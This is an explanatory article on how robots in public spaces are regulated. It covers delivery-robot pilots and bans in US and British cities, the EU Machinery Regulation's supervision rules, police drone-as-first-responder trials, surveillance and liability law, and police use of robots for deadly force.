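Most cities that have acted on delivery robots have chosen trials over bans. Chicago's pilot ends in May 2027 unless the city council renews it, and its permits require companies to report injuries. In September 2026 a deployment error sent several Coco robots onto the same stretch of pavement, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). The driverless car jams in San Francisco were similar but larger.

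Glendale, near Los Angeles, considered a moratorium on delivery robots but decided to develop a pilot programme, according to Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* reports that Culver City approved a one-year pilot in August. Serve alone had 500 robots in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods by this year, up from two neighbourhoods in 2023, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*.

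Philadelphia has less freedom to restrict delivery robots because Pennsylvania law limits what cities can do. In May 2026 a council member proposed a $1,000 surcharge on every robot delivery, which would amount to a ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia lawmakers are skeptical of delivery robots cluttering Center City sidewalks* (2026) notes that cities may still restrict robots that create a safety hazard. State representative Ben Waxman wants the council to use that exception to keep robots off the most crowded streets. His proposal looks more likely to survive a lawsuit than the surcharge, and it deals with the places where robots cause the most trouble.

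In Britain, the charity Living Streets wants delivery robots banned completely from pavements. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reported the demand in October as London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham joined the trials. In polling that the charity cites, half of Britons opposed robots on pavements and four in five thought they could cause problems for blind and disabled pedestrians. The polling is good evidence of public concern, but it doesn't measure how often robots hurt people.

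Privacy claims may become as expensive for these companies as collisions. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* that two proposed class actions filed in October accuse Coco and Serve of scanning Chicago customers' faces and hands without consent. Both companies deny it. Illinois law allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so a large class could claim far more than the cost of property damage such as a broken bus shelter.

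### Europe's rules for mobile machines

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will set safety requirements for new autonomous mobile machines. It covers machines such as warehouse vehicles and farm robots, and probably most delivery robots, which aren't approved as road vehicles. The regulation governs how manufacturers design these machines, but each country decides whether the machines may use the pavement.

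The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires an autonomous machine to have, "where relevant", a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts from a distance. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly. They may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and these commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working.

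The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while following a supervisor's command. It must work in a protected enclosure or be able to detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, and sometimes it must do both. A delivery robot can't work inside an enclosure, so it would need sensors.

Under the regulation, a person who steers a robot remotely is a driver, not a supervisor. A remotely steered robot must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal fails to arrive. An autonomous machine must not operate if its supervisory function is inactive. Read literally, this could leave a robot stopped halfway across a road when its phone connection drops. Manufacturers will have to plan for that, perhaps by having robots check the connection before they leave the kerb.

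The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add requirements specific to artificial intelligence, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, but not in the rest of the United Kingdom.

### Humanoids and security robots

A remote stop is much less useful for a humanoid robot, because a machine that balances on two legs falls over if its motors lose power. A fall could injure a child standing beside it. The International Organization for Standardization has been working on a separate safety standard for robots that need to balance actively.

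Humanoid robots have appeared in public mostly at demonstrations, races and trial police patrols in China, often with handlers nearby. At a half marathon in Beijing in April 2025, one fell at the start and another ran into a railing and brought down its operator. The technology has improved since then. There seems to be no public count of injuries or of the hours humanoids spend among pedestrians, so nobody can calculate a meaningful accident rate.

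The best-known American security robot, Knightscope's K5, is a wheeled patrol robot that weighs about 400 pounds and sends video to human guards. In 2016 one ran into a toddler at a Californian shopping centre. The K5 has no police powers, and its owner can only do what any private property owner can, such as ask someone to leave. Delivery robot laws usually define a robot as a machine that carries goods, so they may not allow patrol robots on public pavements.

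A robot that looks like part of the police can endanger people who rely on it for help. In 2019 NBC News reported that a woman in Huntington Park, California, had pressed the emergency button on a K5 robot marked "police" when a fight broke out. The alert went to the robot's maker, Knightscope, instead of the police, and the robot told her to get out of the way. An emergency button that alerts the police is a reasonable minimum for any machine with police markings.

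### From emergency call to landing

In a drone-as-first-responder programme, police keep drones at fixed sites and send one to an emergency, often ahead of a patrol car. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for American police, describes five steps.

| Step | What people usually do | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Listen to emergency calls, then judge whether a drone would help and can fly safely | Show only calls within range, or launch a drone when a gunshot sensor goes off |
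| Launch and flight | Fly the drone from a rooftop or a remote centre | Fly it to the scene |
| Monitoring | Watch the video, brief officers and sometimes decide that none are needed | Stream video to officers |
| Return | Bring the drone back and check it for damage | Fly it to its dock |
| Record | Write up the flight | Store the video and flight path |

Even police forces with advanced equipment leave most decisions to people. Police drone pilots in Miami Beach still fly most missions manually. The department is testing a feature that launches a drone when an officer requests backup during a traffic stop, and the drone then flies itself to the officer's body camera. According to the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, the agency can quickly waive the usual rule that pilots keep drones in sight.

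The strongest evidence comes from Montgomery County, Maryland, where the criminologist Scott Mourtgos, a former police officer, ran a randomised trial from December 2025 to April 2026. Drone pilots listen to emergency calls live, so they can launch before a dispatcher has processed them. A pilot on the roof keeps the drone in sight. According to the University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*, drones reached the scene a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrols. When both went, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time.

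Pilots decided that 19.5% of the 652 deployments needed no officer, which is about 127 calls, or fewer than one a day. Some of those calls might have needed no police action anyway. Response times also improved on calls without drones, which the university attributes to patrols having a lighter workload. The trial is good evidence that drones arrive quickly, but it doesn't yet show whether they reduce crime or the use of force, or whether they are worth the cost of their pilots.

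Other departments report similar speeds. In Brookhaven, Georgia, drones arrived first on 72% of more than 1,700 calls in 2024, taking 70 seconds on average. A sheriff's office in Oregon reported arrivals in 45 to 120 seconds, using two drones that the manufacturer Skydio supplied free, according to OPB's *Washington County Sheriff’s Office is testing drones as first responders* (2026). But these departments chose which calls suited a drone, and the free trial is also a way for Skydio to sell its drones. Skydio says more than 1,000 agencies use its first-responder technology, whereas CJTTEC found only several dozen with a full programme.

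San Francisco's police planned a more useful test of drones in routine work. According to *Trial Phoenix*, the study would assign drones at random to lower-priority calls and measure waiting times and outcomes.

### Filming on the way to a call

A drone can make an encounter safer by showing officers that a reported gun is a phone or a lighter. But it also flies over the homes and gardens of people who have nothing to do with the call. Montgomery County has promised not to use its drones for patrols, and publishes their flight paths. The drones don't use facial recognition or record sound. These limits are sensible, but a department can often change limits it set itself.

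Chula Vista, California, which began the first American programme in 2018, also publishes records of its flights. WIRED analysed nearly 10,000 of them in 2024 and couldn't connect about one in ten to a relevant emergency call. Some of those flights may have been justified, but the published records didn't show how. CLJC, which advised the police oversight board in Berkeley, California, recommended against buying response drones, partly because it found no empirical basis for buying them. The Montgomery trial weakens that objection with regard to speed, but doesn't address the concern about surveillance.

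American constitutional law gives people limited protection from aerial surveillance by police. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed police to look into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet without a warrant. But in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore programme of continuous tracking, in which aircraft recorded movements across most of the city. Sending a drone to a single call is closer to the helicopter case, though an archive of recordings from thousands of flights could be closer to the Baltimore programme.

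### Who answers for a police machine

Suppose a police drone loses power, falls and breaks a pedestrian's arm. The pedestrian would normally claim negligence against the city under state law, which may cap the award or set a short deadline for filing. If a faulty battery caused the fall, the supplier could be liable too. A federal civil rights claim would probably fail, because an accidental fall isn't an intentional seizure and normally isn't an abuse of power.

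If the drone had instead hovered outside someone's bedroom without good reason, that person could sue the pilot for violating their constitutional rights. Under qualified immunity, the pilot would not have to pay damages unless earlier law had clearly established that such filming was illegal. This is a serious obstacle because courts have decided few cases about drones. Under federal civil rights law, the city would be liable only if the claimant showed that a city policy or custom caused the violation.

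A written drone policy could help the claimant if the policy allowed the filming. If the pilot broke the policy, the city could blame the pilot, who might be immune. The supplier would rarely be liable for how police chose to use a drone that worked properly.

Accountability is weakest when several people share a mistake. If a drone pilot mistakes a phone for a gun and reports it, and an officer shoots the person holding it, a court will judge the officer largely on what the officer reasonably believed. The pilot may also be hard to hold responsible, because the pilot didn't fire. The recording should help establish who said what, if the department keeps and releases it.

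British claimants face fewer of these barriers. A chief constable is liable for officers' unlawful conduct in the course of their duties, and British law has no equivalent of American qualified immunity.

### Robots and deadly force

On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to the gunman by remote control and detonated the explosive. The blast killed him, and this was apparently the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

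In Dallas, officers, not the robot, chose the target and the explosive, and the police chief approved the plan, so responsibility was arguably clearer than in many shootings. The dispute is about whether police had to kill the suspect. American police may use deadly force against someone who poses an immediate threat of death or serious injury. A robot lets officers stay out of the line of fire, which makes it safer to wait and weakens the case for killing. The Dallas police argued that other options would have exposed officers to great danger.

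A new California law required elected officials to approve police use of military equipment, including some robots. Under this law, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted 8 to 3 on 29 November 2022 to let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would do. Only senior officers could have authorised it. After protests, the board reversed the decision a week later and barred deadly force by robot while a committee reconsidered the policy.

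Later rules have mostly been local. In 2023 Los Angeles accepted a four-legged police robot on condition that it carry no weapons or facial recognition software. Federal law still appears to have no specific rules on armed police ground robots, so the ordinary rules on deadly force apply.

An unarmed robot can remove much of the danger to officers. In March 2024, a man barricaded in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a state police robot dog that officers had sent in to find him. He might otherwise have shot an officer. Under a ban on armed robots, police could still use unarmed ones this way, but they would lose an option in a rare case like Dallas. If a city allows an exception, a named senior officer should have to approve each use and explain it publicly afterwards. The officer's approval would mean little if software chose whom to attack.
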